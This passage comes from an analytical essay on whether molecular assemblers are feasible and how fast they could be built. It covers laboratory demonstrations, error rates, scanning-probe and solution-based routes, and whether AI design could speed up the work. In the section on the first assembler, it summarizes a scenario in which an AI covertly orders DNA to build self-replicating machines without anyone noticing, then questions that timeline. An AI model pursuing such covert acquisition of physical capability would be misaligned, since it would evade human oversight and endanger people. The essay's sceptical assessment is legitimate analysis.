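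titotal guesses that molecular manufacturing is at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if it is possible at all. The failure is strong evidence against that particular route but only weak evidence against others, since one experimental team spent less than a year on diamond. As titotal notes, there are enormously many other materials.

### What laboratories can do

Researchers either move individual atoms with the very sharp needle of a scanning probe or use chemistry to make molecular machines by the billion in solution. The table lists some of the best results that have a published scale or error rate.

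| Demonstration | Scale | Speed or errors |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic memory, Delft, 2016 | About 8,000 bits, each stored in the position of a missing chlorine atom | About 10 minutes to write 64 bits, at −196 °C |
| Molecular machine that links amino acids, Manchester, 2013 | Adds three amino acids in a set order | About 12 hours per link; a cell's ribosome makes 15 to 20 a second |
| Molecular arm, Manchester, 2016 | Moves a small molecule between two sites | 79–85% of molecules reach the other site |
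| DNA origami, Munich, 2018 | Folded DNA structures around 100 nanometres across | 48–95% of strands in place, depending on position |
| Self-copying DNA tiles, New York, 2017 | Over seven million copies of a seed pattern | 24 cycles of heat and ultraviolet light |

The New York system grew exponentially, but like the Lego robot, it only assembled finished parts. The researchers supplied the tiles, and the system linked them into the right pattern.

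Researchers have also continued to work on controlled reactions at surfaces. The National Research Council described researchers removing chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and putting single phosphorus atoms into the gaps. Later groups used this method to make a transistor from one phosphorus atom and small quantum devices. In 2025 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported that molecules fixed to a silicon surface could reliably pull hydrogen atoms off a probe. This is mechanosynthesis, but it removes atoms rather than building a part.

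These error rates are far too high for a replicator. If a copy has a billion atoms and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of going into the wrong place, the copy comes out perfect 37% of the time. At one in a million, each copy has about a thousand errors. Cells copy DNA with roughly one error per billion letters, but only because they check and repair their work. Drexler proposes spare parts and designs that tolerate failures, which would relax the requirement but not remove it. A machine that misplaces one part in five, like the Manchester arm, couldn't make a working copy of anything complicated.

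### The first assembler

Growth from a gram of self-replicating machines would take weeks, so the total time depends almost entirely on how long the first gram takes to make. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* supposes that a very capable AI could order the DNA it needs within a few weeks and have its first machines copying themselves days later, without anyone noticing. The paper is about AI takeover, but the same schedule would let a tiny group overtake a state. The schedule assumes that the design works more or less on the first attempt.

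One possible route to a first assembler is to build it atom by atom with a scanning-probe microscope. Such instruments usually need a very good vacuum, strong cooling, an atomically flat surface and a tip that ends in a single atom. They can cost around $1 million, which a small group could afford, but they are slow. At one atom a second, building Drexler's billion-atom assembler would take 32 years. The first machine would therefore have to be much simpler, or use larger building blocks. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* describes a simpler kind that would only join tiny parts that people had made in some other way.

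Drexler prefers to start in solution. Molecules would assemble themselves into simple machines that give some control over reactions, and each generation would build a better one. This approach needs an ordinary biochemistry laboratory, suppliers of DNA and proteins, and microscopes good enough to show whether the parts formed correctly. In his 2015 talk, Drexler described devices around 100 nanometres across, with about 10¹⁵ of them in a gram. They would move over 1,000 times a second but switch between kinds of building block only about once every ten seconds. To make its own weight in a day, each device would have to add many blocks of one kind between switches. Zyvex Labs, a company that works on atomic-scale fabrication, points out that a practical assembler is a system of billions of parts working together, which is at least as hard to build as a single arm.

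AI could reduce the number of failed designs. In 2023 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported that 19% of the binding proteins it designed with an AI model, RFdiffusion, worked when tested, roughly a hundred times the rate of its earlier method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that simulations could often replace experiments in biochemistry and materials science, and that AI researchers could plan the remaining experiments very carefully. But most of the RFdiffusion designs still failed, and binding to a target is much simpler than building a machine.

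titotal doubts that theory could replace experiments. Exact quantum calculations are far too slow for large molecules, so scientists use approximations, and good simulations can still take weeks on a supercomputer. The conflicting results for the germanium tool show how unreliable the approximations can be. People also have to order materials, prepare samples and work out what went wrong. Commenters replied that a patient AI could wait months for a simulation, and could find better approximations or run robot laboratories. They have a point about the calculations. But no simulation would have solved Moriarty's problem, which was that he couldn't see the surface.

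Experiments that must be done in sequence also limit the speed. Suppose the route has 50 steps, each needing the tools from the step before, and each round of making and testing takes two weeks. At five rounds per step, the project would take almost ten years. If AI design cut the average to 1.2 rounds, it would take 2.3 years. Finishing in a few weeks would require almost no sequential steps, or rounds that lasted hours.

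A small group would also have to be the only one that knew how to build an assembler. Universities, companies and government laboratories in many countries have the relevant skills and instruments, and any AI good enough to design an assembler for the group could probably design one for a state that had access to it.
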